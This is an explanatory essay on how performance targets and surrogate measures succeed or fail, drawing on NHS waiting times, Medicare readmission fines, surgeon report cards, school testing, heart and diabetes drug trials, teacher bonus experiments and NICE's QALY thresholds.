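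The estimate that deaths fell at all depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected them to treat patients close to the limit, the method would have missed the harm. Gruber and colleagues found that a queue of patients close to the limit delayed new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours, but did not delay those likely to leave sooner. Moving the start of the affected range to between 160 and 200 minutes made little difference.

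The second assumption is that doctors did not choose which patients to hurry based on their health. If they had hurried the healthier ones, the method would have overestimated how many of the hurried patients would have died without the target, and so overstated how many lives it saved. The hurried patients were about as old as those left waiting and as likely to have come by ambulance, and their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. But the traits in the records explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in who died, so doctors could have acted on signs that the records omit. However, a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit in any hour, and about as many doctors, so doctors had little room to choose.

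False recording is less of a worry here than it was for the ambulance figures. If staff had made up convenient times, some final digits would be more common than others, and by this test fewer than 1 per cent of times looked wrong. Making up times would also not reduce patients' risk of dying.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2023) estimates what would happen if the incentive to meet the four-hour target were suddenly removed while staffing, computer systems and budgets stayed the same. It does not estimate the effect of introducing the target in 2004, when hospitals also reorganized their departments and built software to track each patient. It also does not establish that four hours is the best limit.

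### The target in 2026

Ministers have repeatedly considered replacing the target with a more clinical one. A 2020 proposal would have set time limits for treating named emergencies such as strokes and sepsis. The Institute for Fiscal Studies thought this might save as many lives or more, but warned that doctors often don't know what is wrong with a patient on arrival. Unlike a target for all patients, a target for confirmed strokes would not speed up care for someone whose stroke looks like a headache, and it would give hospitals a reason to adjust the diagnosis.

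The 95 per cent standard remains in force, but the NHS has not met it over a full year since 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports performance of 74.9 per cent in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent three years earlier. In the major departments, which treat the most serious cases, it was 60.9 per cent. Officials now set interim targets, which Patient Safety Learning gives as 78 per cent for 2025–26, 82 per cent for the following year and 85 per cent by 2028–29. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) reports that performance reached 77.1 per cent in March 2026, the best since July 2021.

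Gruber and colleagues studied years when most hospitals were close to the standard, so their estimate may not hold for hospitals this far from it. A four-hour target also gives staff no reason to hurry a patient who has already waited five hours, because that patient counts as one failure whether they leave in ten minutes or the next morning. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 patients spent over 24 hours in A&E in 2025. It points to full wards and to patients who are well enough to leave but have not been discharged, rather than to the target, and notes that large staff increases have brought only modest gains.

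### A penalty for readmissions

A 2010 law created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, under which Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, fines hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of going home. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Each hospital's limit is the number of readmissions Medicare would expect given how ill its patients are. The fines began in October 2012 and can now reach 3 per cent of everything Medicare pays the hospital.

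A readmission is sometimes a sign of careless treatment, but a patient with heart failure may also need one. A hospital that turned such a patient away would improve its figures, so the worry was that fewer readmissions might mean more deaths at home.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. They divided the decade into four periods, two before the law and two after, and compared the change in mortality from each period to the next. The table gives the change in the percentage of patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

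| Condition | Before the law | After the announcement | After the fines began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

Deaths after heart failure were already becoming more common, but they rose faster once the program was announced. Deaths after pneumonia had been stable and then rose. Most of the increase for both conditions was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping sick people out.

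However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths after the fines began for any of the three conditions when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days of discharge. Suppose a patient who would have died in hospital on the tenth day goes home on the eighth and dies there two days later. The earlier discharge adds a death to the count after discharge but doesn't change the count after admission, and the patient lives just as long. Wadhera and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the program caused deaths, and called for more research.

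Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) studied the same three conditions but found no evidence that the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program had raised mortality in hospital or after discharge. Both teams based their comparisons on the program's start dates, so anything else that changed at about the same time could distort the results.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, instead compared hospitals that faced larger likely fines with those that faced smaller ones. If the fines mattered, the more exposed hospitals should have changed more. He concluded that hospitals' responses explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and that deaths from heart attacks also fell. An earlier version of the paper put the effects at 5 per cent fewer readmissions and 3 per cent fewer deaths within 30 days. Gupta traced about half of the response to better care and also examined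 changes in whom hospitals admitted, so even his favourable findings may partly reflect the selection of patients.

### Whether readmissions fell because of the fines

It is uncertain whether the program reduced readmissions, though the dispute over deaths rests on the assumption that it did. Medicare compares actual readmissions with an expected number based on the illnesses that hospitals record. If a hospital has 20 readmissions against an expected 20, its ratio is 1. If its doctors then record more of each patient's other illnesses, the expected number might rise to 22, and the ratio would drop to 0.91 even though the hospital still had 20 readmissions.

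The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63 per cent of the reported reduction in readmissions to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. Recorded secondary diagnoses increased by 39 per cent at hospitals subject to the program and by 20 per cent at exempt hospitals. The researchers could not tell whether hospitals had begun to exaggerate patients' illnesses or had previously recorded too few diagnoses.

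In January 2011, Medicare also made a change unrelated to the fines, allowing hospitals to list more secondary diagnoses for each patient. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found a large, abrupt rise in recorded illness from that date, and a smaller one linked to incentives for electronic records. It is therefore fairly well established that the measure was inflated, but the extra space for diagnoses may have caused much of the inflation, and that part would not be a Goodhart failure.

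Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argued that the program did very little. A hospital's fine is zero up to its expected number of readmissions and rises with each one above it. If fines change what hospitals do, their later readmissions should show a bend at that point. Ziedan and Kaestner found little sign of one, and concluded that most earlier research had used designs that could not isolate the program's effect.

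Ziedan and Kaestner also gave reasons to expect a small effect. They cite an estimate that only 11 per cent of readmissions are preventable, and staff struggle to identify those patients in advance. Two-thirds of 30-day readmissions happen after the first week, when a patient's own habits and other doctors matter more than the hospital. Medicare fined more than half of hospitals in each of the first five years, which Ziedan and Kaestner attribute largely to patient characteristics that its adjustment misses.

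These arguments are persuasive about the incentive at the margin, but they don't rule out a broader response. If publicity around the program led every hospital to telephone its patients after discharge, readmissions would fall everywhere and there would be no bend at the threshold. Readmissions did fall for conditions the program didn't cover, which could reflect a response across whole hospitals or a decline with other causes. This evidence doesn't establish whether the program increased or reduced deaths.

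### Published death rates for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. Patients could use these report cards to avoid bad surgeons, and surgeons had a reason to improve. But surgeons could also lower their published death rate by refusing to operate on the patients most likely to die.

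Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons still had a reason to refuse some difficult cases because the adjustment didn't capture everything they could see. Suppose two patients have the same age, diagnosis and test results, so the formula gives each a 4 per cent risk of dying. If the surgeon notices that one of them is frail and has perhaps a 10 per cent risk, operating on that patient will, on average, make the surgeon look worse than they are.

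*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the states began publishing report cards. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack, so the study followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as patients who had surgery. If report cards merely led surgeons to avoid risky patients, the surgical death rate would fall but heart attack patients as a whole would do no better.

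Dranove and colleagues found that, under report cards in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients became healthier relative to heart attack patients in general, a sign that providers were selecting healthier patients for surgery. The report cards also did some good, since sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases. On balance, however, care became more expensive and patients' health outcomes got worse, especially among the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

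### Pupils near the pass mark

A school can also select which pupils get its teachers' attention. If officials count only the share of pupils who pass, raising one pupil's score from 49 to 50 may improve the school's result, while raising another's from 20 to 40 does not.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores in Chicago after two reforms, the city's own accountability policy of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002. They compared pupils tested after each reform with pupils who had similar scores at a younger age but took the same kind of test before the reform. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The required standard differed between grades and years, and the gains tended to shift towards pupils close to whichever standard applied. This pattern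 is hard to explain by a general improvement in teaching.

The weakest pupils did not gain, but this does not mean they learned less than before. The pupils in the middle may also have gained less than their scores suggest, because Neal and Schanzenbach measured progress on the tests that carried the rewards. The study is strong evidence of where schools directed their effort, but weaker evidence of how much pupils learned overall.

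### Texas pupils at the age of 25

Adult earnings are a better check on a school target than another test, because teachers can't raise pupils' later earnings by coaching them for an exam. Earnings measure knowledge only indirectly, but they reflect whether schooling had lasting value.

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into college and work. The state rated each school largely by its pass rates on TAAS, the test on which Klein and colleagues found that younger pupils' gains were inflated. The lowest rating was "Low-Performing", and a school with high enough pass rates could be rated "Recognized". Texas raised its requirements over the decade, and each school's intake was stronger in some years than in others. Deming and colleagues could therefore predict how close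 each year group would bring its school to a rating threshold, and compare year groups that attended the same school when it was under more or less pressure.

Pupils scored higher on the test when their school was in danger of the lowest rating. Years later, they were also more likely to have gone to college and finished a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned around 1 per cent more. The pressure benefited the pupils, although some of the gain in scores may have been inflation.

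Pupils at schools that had a chance of being rated Recognized did not benefit overall, and those with low scores did considerably worse in education and earnings. These schools were more likely to classify low-scoring pupils as having special educational needs, which at the time removed their scores from the rating. Schools at risk of the lowest rating may have had too many low-scoring pupils to remove this way, and so had to teach them.

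### What separated the helpful targets from the harmful ones

Publishing surgeons' death rates did harm, while limiting emergency department waits probably saved lives, even though a death rate is much closer to what patients care about than a waiting time. A measure is therefore not a safe target just because it is close to what people care about. In these cases, it mattered more what staff could most easily do to improve the figure. Emergency departments had little control over who arrived, so they moved patients through faster and admitted some who didn't need a bed. The unnecessary admissions were largely wasteful, but moving patients through faster was useful. Surgeons could improve their figures by declining patients, and schools seeking a higher rating could reclassify pupils.

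The starting point probably mattered too. Gruber and colleagues infer that emergency departments without a target kept patients waiting longer than was good for them, so pressure to work faster helped, as it does at first for the imaginary hospital that divides ten hours between prompt and thorough care. The Texas schools close to the lowest rating may similarly have been doing too little for their weakest pupils. The readmissions penalty is different because hospitals had few proven ways to prevent readmissions, and a target may do little good or harm beyond the fines themselves if staff can hardly affect the outcome it measures.

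This explanation comes after the fact and rests on a handful of policies. The Texas comparison supports it best, because the effects on weak pupils had opposite signs at the two thresholds even though the state, test and years were the same. But the schools at the two thresholds also differed in other ways, including their pupils' initial achievement, so the ease of excluding pupils may not be the whole reason.

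## Randomized trials that rewarded test scores or treated clinical markers

When a lottery decides which schools offer a bonus or which patients take a drug, the two groups start out alike except for chance differences, which tend to shrink as the groups get larger. If their results later diverge, the likely cause is the bonus or the drug rather than differences between the schools or patients that would choose it and those that wouldn't. The Texas comparison could not rule out such differences.

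Medical trials also provide evidence about targets that nobody is gaming. A surrogate marker is a laboratory or clinical reading that doctors use in place of an outcome that matters to the patient. It becomes a target when doctors choose treatments to bring it to a certain level. They usually earn nothing extra for a better reading and want the patient to live.

### Irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people often get extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

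According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, the patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats one of the trial drugs could suppress, and gave each patient either that drug or a placebo. Judged by the marker, the drug therefore worked for everyone assigned to it.

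In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of 10 months, and the table breaks them down by cause.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
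| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3 per cent) | 26 (3.5 per cent) |

The drugs killed about one patient in every 21 who took them. Some died of the kind of event that the drugs were supposed to prevent. Others died of shock after a new heart attack, which killed 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo. Non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have made hearts less able to survive a new attack, but the investigators did not know the mechanism.

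A second trial tested a third drug, moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this trial also ended early, in 1992, because of higher mortality. It adds that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

CAST is very strong evidence about people who have recently had a heart attack. The 2026 review argues that doctors have since applied CAST's results too broadly, to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial did not study.

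### Near-normal blood sugar

Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Adults without diabetes usually have a level below 6 per cent. Among people with type 2 diabetes, a level one percentage point higher is associated with a 12 to 14 per cent higher risk of death. Some guidelines therefore recommended near-normal levels for selected patients, although no sufficiently large randomized trial had tested whether lowering blood sugar that far prevented heart attacks and strokes.

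The ACCORD Study Group (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, reported a trial of 10,251 patients in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, and they had heart disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 per cent in half of them and between 7.0 and 7.9 per cent in the rest. Within a year the median levels were 6.4 and 7.5 per cent.

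The trial's government funder stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 of the 5,128 patients in the intensive group had died (5.0 per cent), compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group (4.0 per cent). That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (3.6 against 4.6 per cent) but more deaths from heart disease, strokes and related causes (2.6 against 1.8 per cent).

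If the earlier association between HbA1c and death had been entirely causal, a 1.1-point difference should have reduced deaths in the intensive group by about an eighth, to fewer than 180, but 257 patients in that group died.

The increase in deaths is less certain than the one in CAST. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 1 per cent to a 46 per cent higher death rate, and death from any cause was one of several secondary outcomes. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* followed the survivors for longer and found no overall effect on deaths from any cause, though cardiovascular deaths remained more common in the intensive group.

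*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two similar trials. Deaths were 7 per cent lower with intensive treatment in ADVANCE and 6.5 per cent higher in VADT, but chance could explain either result. The three trials are therefore fairly strong evidence that very low glucose targets did not reduce deaths over a few years in patients like these, but weaker evidence that the targets increased deaths.

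### Why a better reading need not mean a better outcome

Sometimes a marker is only a sign of the underlying problem. If a scarred heart causes both extra beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the scar, which can still kill the patient. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. By itself, it would make a treatment ineffective but would not cause additional deaths.

A treatment does harm when it also affects the patient in ways that the marker doesn't capture. The change in a patient's risk is the sum of two parts:

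change in risk = (effect of the marker on risk × change in the marker) + effect of the treatment by other routes.

Suppose a drug lowers a marker by 10 units, and each unit cuts the patient's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, so the risk falls by one point. If the drug also adds three points by weakening the heart, the risk rises by two points overall, even though the marker was a cause of death and the drug improved it. Doctors can't learn about the harm to the heart from records of patients who never took the drug.

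In ACCORD, intensive treatment may also have affected patients through drug interactions, weight gain or dangerously low blood sugar. The US National Institutes of Health release *ACCORD Clinical Trial Publishes Results* (2008) reports that 52 per cent of the intensive group took three oral drugs plus insulin, compared with 16 per cent of the standard group. Episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help were three times as common in the intensive group, but reviewers judged that they had probably caused only one death in each group. The ACCORD researchers did not find a clear explanation for the intensive group's higher death rate.

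The intensive group in ADVANCE reached the same median HbA1c as the one in ACCORD, 6.4 per cent, but without extra deaths. ADVANCE patients started at a lower level (7.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 in ACCORD), and fewer of those treated intensively had severe low blood sugar (2.7 per cent, compared with 16.2). How doctors lowered HbA1c may have mattered more than the level patients reached, although the trials differed in other ways too.

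CAST is the clearest case of a Goodhart failure without dishonest agents. The marker improved while patients' health got worse, even though the heart recordings were accurate and the doctors were trying to save lives. Checking the records for errors would not have revealed the harm. It took a comparison group to reveal it, because a doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months, among people who were already at risk, and could hardly have noticed the difference.

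### Where blood sugar was a good target

Targeting blood sugar has worked better for preventing damage to small blood vessels, which can harm the eyes, kidneys and nerves. *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* cites two trials, one in type 1 diabetes and one in type 2, in which bringing HbA1c below 7 per cent reduced this damage.

Treatment also protected the heart in some patients, but this took years. In the type 1 trial, patients who had received intensive treatment early in their illness later had 57 per cent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. People with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes also had fewer cardiovascular problems after ten years. ACCORD's patients had already had diabetes for ten years on average, and their doctors aimed for lower blood sugar.

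Doctors can judge how good a marker HbA1c is only for a particular outcome, group of patients and range of values. For example, a trial showing that a target of 7 per cent protects eyesight doesn't establish that a target of 6 per cent prevents death.

### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Teachers can learn how officials score them, so a trial of bonuses tests both the measure and how teachers respond to it. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes went to teachers at schools whose pupils had the highest or most improved average scores on government exams. Each prize, such as a suit or a tea set, was worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary.

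The charity wanted to stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed an exam received zero in English and 15 points out of 100 in most subjects, less than guessing would usually earn. The rule raised the share of pupils who sat the exams by 7 percentage points in the second year, but the dropout rate did not fall. Teachers had persuaded pupils who were already enrolled to turn up on exam day.

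Higher attendance at the exams accounted for most of the schools' gains under the prize formula. The formula gave an absent pupil about 13 points on average across the seven subjects, while a typical pupil who took the exams scored 38. If 7 more pupils in every 100 take the exams and score 38 instead of 13, the school's average rises by 1.75 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, even if no one learns anything. The total gain was 0.22 standard deviations.

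Scores among pupils who sat the government exams also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also gave its own English and mathematics exam, which had no prizes attached and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. The estimated effect on that exam in the second year was −0.02 standard deviations.

Teachers' behaviour is consistent with narrow gains. Schools with prizes held more exam preparation sessions, but their teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more, but their pupils' reports did not support this. On the hardest part of the charity's English test, pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on other questions, perhaps because their teachers had told them never to leave one blank.

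This is good evidence that the prize formula overstated pupils' gains. Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in any broader measure, so the result is not evidence of harm. They also caution that the difference between the effects on the two exams was not itself statistically significant.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the progress of their own pupils. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 offered no bonus.

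In the first year, teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point gained in average mathematics and language scores after the first five. A gain of 9 points earned 2,000 rupees, about a quarter of a month's salary. Because the formula used average gains, every pupil's progress counted, whereas Chicago's schools had mainly needed to lift pupils over a pass mark. Outside teams gave the tests and marked them centrally, and a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress.

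After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other schools. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, neither of which carried a bonus. They did better both on questions like those in their textbooks and on conceptual questions, which tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 standard deviations.

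Bonuses also raised scores more than spending a similar amount on an extra teacher or on school materials did. That spending raised scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. As in Kenya, the bonuses did not improve teachers' attendance. Teachers in the bonus schools were more likely to report setting extra homework, holding classes after hours and giving practice tests.

The science results suggest that teaching one subject helped pupils learn others, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils' progress in mathematics and language accounted for their gains in the unrewarded subjects. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, even if the teacher doesn't change the science lessons.

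### Why the two trials differed

| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Who competed or qualified | Whole schools, of which about half won | Individual teachers or whole schools, with no limit on winners |
| Typical reward | 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary for winners | About 3 per cent of a year's salary |
| Rewarded tests | Existing government exams, almost all multiple choice | New tests with a mixture of question types |
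| Gain on rewarded tests | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Result on unrewarded tests | −0.02 in English and mathematics | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |

The size of the reward probably doesn't explain the difference, because 3 per cent of a year's salary is 36 per cent of a month's. Room for more effort probably doesn't explain it either, because teachers in both places were often absent and could have done much more.

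Individual rewards may explain part of the difference between the results in India and Kenya. After two years, individual bonuses in India raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses by only 0.15, about the same as the gain from Kenya's group prizes. The typical Indian school also had three teachers, compared with 12 in Kenya, so each teacher had more influence over a group bonus.

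The rewarded tests also differed. Kenyan teachers knew the format of the government exams and could drill pupils in multiple-choice technique. In India, most questions were new each year and many required a written answer, so teaching the subject was a more reliable way to earn the bonus.

However, the unrewarded tests may not have been equally demanding checks. In Kenya, the second-year audit exam had a different format from the rewarded one. India's science and social studies tests came from the same project as the rewarded tests, and Glewwe and colleagues point out that test-taking skills might have carried over. Muralidharan and Sundararaman answer this concern fairly well by showing that, in the second year, pupils in the bonus schools gained 3.7 percentage points on questions that were not multiple choice, almost as much as the 4.2 points they gained on multiple-choice questions.

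The results may also differ less than they appear to. The Kenyan estimate of −0.02 is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to a gain of about 0.11, as large as the Indian gain in science. The two trials also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of design. *Pay by Design*, which compares several bonus formulas directly, notes that there is little evidence that complex schemes that are appealing in theory work better than simple ones.

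Bonuses can also fail to change anything. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect on learning.

### Small rewards over two years

Teachers had little time to learn how to game these schemes. Some Kenyan teachers did not fully understand until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils lowered their chances of winning, and the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers had no reason to suspect cheating in the first year but found two cases in the second. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expect that teachers would become more sophisticated about the formula if it became permanent policy.

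The problem does not always get worse with time. A longer follow-up of the Indian schools with individual bonuses found pupils 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 ahead in social studies, though those subjects were still not rewarded. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes ended, but the exam results for that year are too imprecise to show whether pupils kept what they had learned.

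The stakes were also modest. Teachers could miss out on a tea set or a few thousand rupees, but no one could lose a job over the results. In Chicago, by contrast, a school on probation could lose its whole staff. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how teachers behave when their jobs are at risk.

Finally, the Indian researchers protected the measure in ways a government might not. Independent testing cost about 5,000 rupees per school each year, while the bonuses cost 6,000 to 10,000. A ministry could save most of the testing cost by letting teachers test their own pupils, but that would be a different scheme from the one that succeeded in the trial.

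## Quality-adjusted life years in drug appraisal and health rationing

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments that do different things. One drug gives cancer patients a few more months, while another relieves arthritis for decades without extending anyone's life. Waiting times and blood sugar readings don't help with that choice, so health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length of life and health during it into one number. A QALY is closer to what patients care about than a waiting time is, but people have to supply the weights and forecasts used to calculate it.

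### How a QALY is built

To calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), an analyst multiplies the years spent in each state of health by a weight for that state and adds up the results. Full health has a weight of 1, death has a weight of 0, and poorer health has a fractional weight. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 evaluation by the US Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a group of people who live on average for 65.2 years in good health, 4.5 years with a disability that does not confine them to bed (weight 0.59) and 1.9 years in bed (weight 0.34). Their 71.6 years of life come to 65.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 68.5 QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between total QALYs with and without it.

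The weights come from surveys. Researchers may ask people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would accept 8 healthy years in place of 10 years with a condition gives it a weight of 0.8. Researchers may instead ask people to choose between living with the condition and taking a gamble on a cure. The easiest method is to ask people to place the condition on a scale from death to perfect health.

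Asking people to rate health on a scale can give strange answers. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) cites a survey about a pea-sized cyst that hurts mildly about once a month and doesn't affect the use of the hand. People rated life with it at 92 out of 100 on average. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 13 people of the cyst would do more good than saving one person's life for the same number of years. Baron and Ubel suggest that people exaggerate small departures from normal health.

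### The threshold in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs to recommend to the NHS in England. Its committees divide a drug's extra cost by the QALYs it adds, both measured against existing treatment. A drug that costs £30,000 more and adds 1.2 QALYs costs £25,000 per QALY. If it really adds only 0.8, it costs £37,500 per QALY.

For its first 26 years, NICE used a standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, a drug was supposed to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. If it fell within the range, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. Above £30,000, they did not regard it as cost-effective.

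On 1 December 2025 NICE announced a new threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes this as the first formal increase since NICE began. NICE (2026) confirmed in April that the new range had taken effect. The range applies to new appraisals and those already under way, but NICE will not routinely reopen earlier refusals. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five.

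The example drug would therefore be at the bottom of the current range if it added 1.2 QALYs, and above the top if it added 0.8.

### What a manufacturer can change

A manufacturer usually has to estimate much of a drug's benefit with a model, because trials end before most patients have died. Suppose patients gain 0.4 QALYs during a trial and the model projects another 0.8 afterwards. The table shows how the answer depends on that projection, on the treatment the manufacturer chooses for comparison, and on the price. All figures are invented.

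| Assumption | Additional cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's model | £30,000 | 1.2 | £25,000 |
| The benefit after the trial is half as large | £30,000 | 0.8 | £37,500 |
| The comparison is with a better existing drug, which costs £3,000 more than the old one and adds 0.3 QALYs | £27,000 | 0.9 | £30,000 |
| The benefit after the trial is half as large, and the manufacturer cuts the price by £6,000 | £24,000 | 0.8 | £30,000 |

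The manufacturer controls the price. It can propose the other two inputs, but a committee may reject them. A manufacturer that knows the threshold can also work backwards from it, since the most it can charge above the cost of existing treatment is

threshold × QALYs gained.

At £35,000 per QALY, a modelled gain of 1.2 QALYs justifies an additional £42,000 in spending per patient, and a gain of 0.8 justifies £28,000. Each additional tenth of a QALY in the model is worth £3,500 per patient, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to prefer optimistic assumptions about survival.

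Pricing up to a threshold is not in itself a Goodhart failure. If the modelled gain is accurate, the NHS gets health at a price it has agreed to pay. Bunching at New York's pass marks exposed false figures, but a cluster of drugs just under the threshold would not, because a company can get under it honestly by cutting its price.

Exaggerating a drug's QALY gain causes measure inflation and can also harm patients, though usually not the ones who take the drug. Suppose the NHS could buy one QALY for £30,000 elsewhere. If it spends £30,000 on the drug and gets 0.8 QALYs instead of the promised 1.2, patients as a whole lose 0.2 QALYs. The loss might fall on people whose hip operations are delayed, and they would never learn that spending on the drug caused the delay.

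A threshold that is too high does the same damage even if every model is accurate. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) consulted on giving ministers the power to set NICE's threshold and decided to go ahead. According to DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), some respondents feared that a higher threshold would reduce the population's health by drawing money from other services. The department replied that an elected government should decide how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. That is a fair point about who should decide, but it doesn't address the concern about health. The threshold increase was part of a trade agreement with the United States, and NICE (2025) lists support for the drug industry among its aims, so the threshold no longer reflects only what the NHS must give up to pay for a drug.

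### Who paid for the study

Most of the evidence that companies inflate QALY gains comes from comparing published studies that companies sponsored with studies that they didn't. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of cost-effectiveness modelling, reports the main figures from one such comparison, which Xie and Zhou published in the *BMJ* in 2022. It covered 8,192 studies published between 1976 and 2021, of which industry had sponsored 2,437. The cost per QALY was below $50,000 in 78.7 per cent of the sponsored studies and 65.4 per cent of the others. The odds of a result below $50,000 were therefore about twice as high for sponsored studies, before any adjustment for other differences between the studies.

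*Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* found a similar gap across 19,946 estimates. When analysts counted only costs to the health sector, the median was $18,000 per QALY with industry sponsorship and $31,000 without. When they counted costs to society, the medians were $27,000 and $36,000. The two samples cover nearly the same years and probably share many studies, so their results should not count as two independent findings.

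Company-sponsored studies may report better value because companies sponsor studies of better drugs. A company knows its own products and has little reason to pay for an analysis of one that is poor value. Independent researchers may be drawn to expensive and controversial drugs. Companies can also leave disappointing studies unpublished, which would make the average of the published figures misleading even if each figure were correct.

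Comparisons within one disease deal with part of this reply. *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy* examined drugs for advanced breast cancer using net monetary benefit, which is the value of the QALYs gained, at a given threshold, minus the additional cost. At £30,000 per QALY, the example drug has a net benefit of £6,000 if it adds 1.2 QALYs and a net loss of £6,000 if it adds 0.8. The paper reports a positive net benefit in 14 of 25 industry-sponsored results and only 1 of 23 others. The second group included studies that didn't report a sponsor, so companies may have paid for some of them too.

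The same review found no apparent link between sponsorship and study quality. The sponsored studies may have been sound and the drugs in them better. But a study that follows good practice can still assume that a drug keeps working for ten years after the trial, and that assumption may not lower its quality score.

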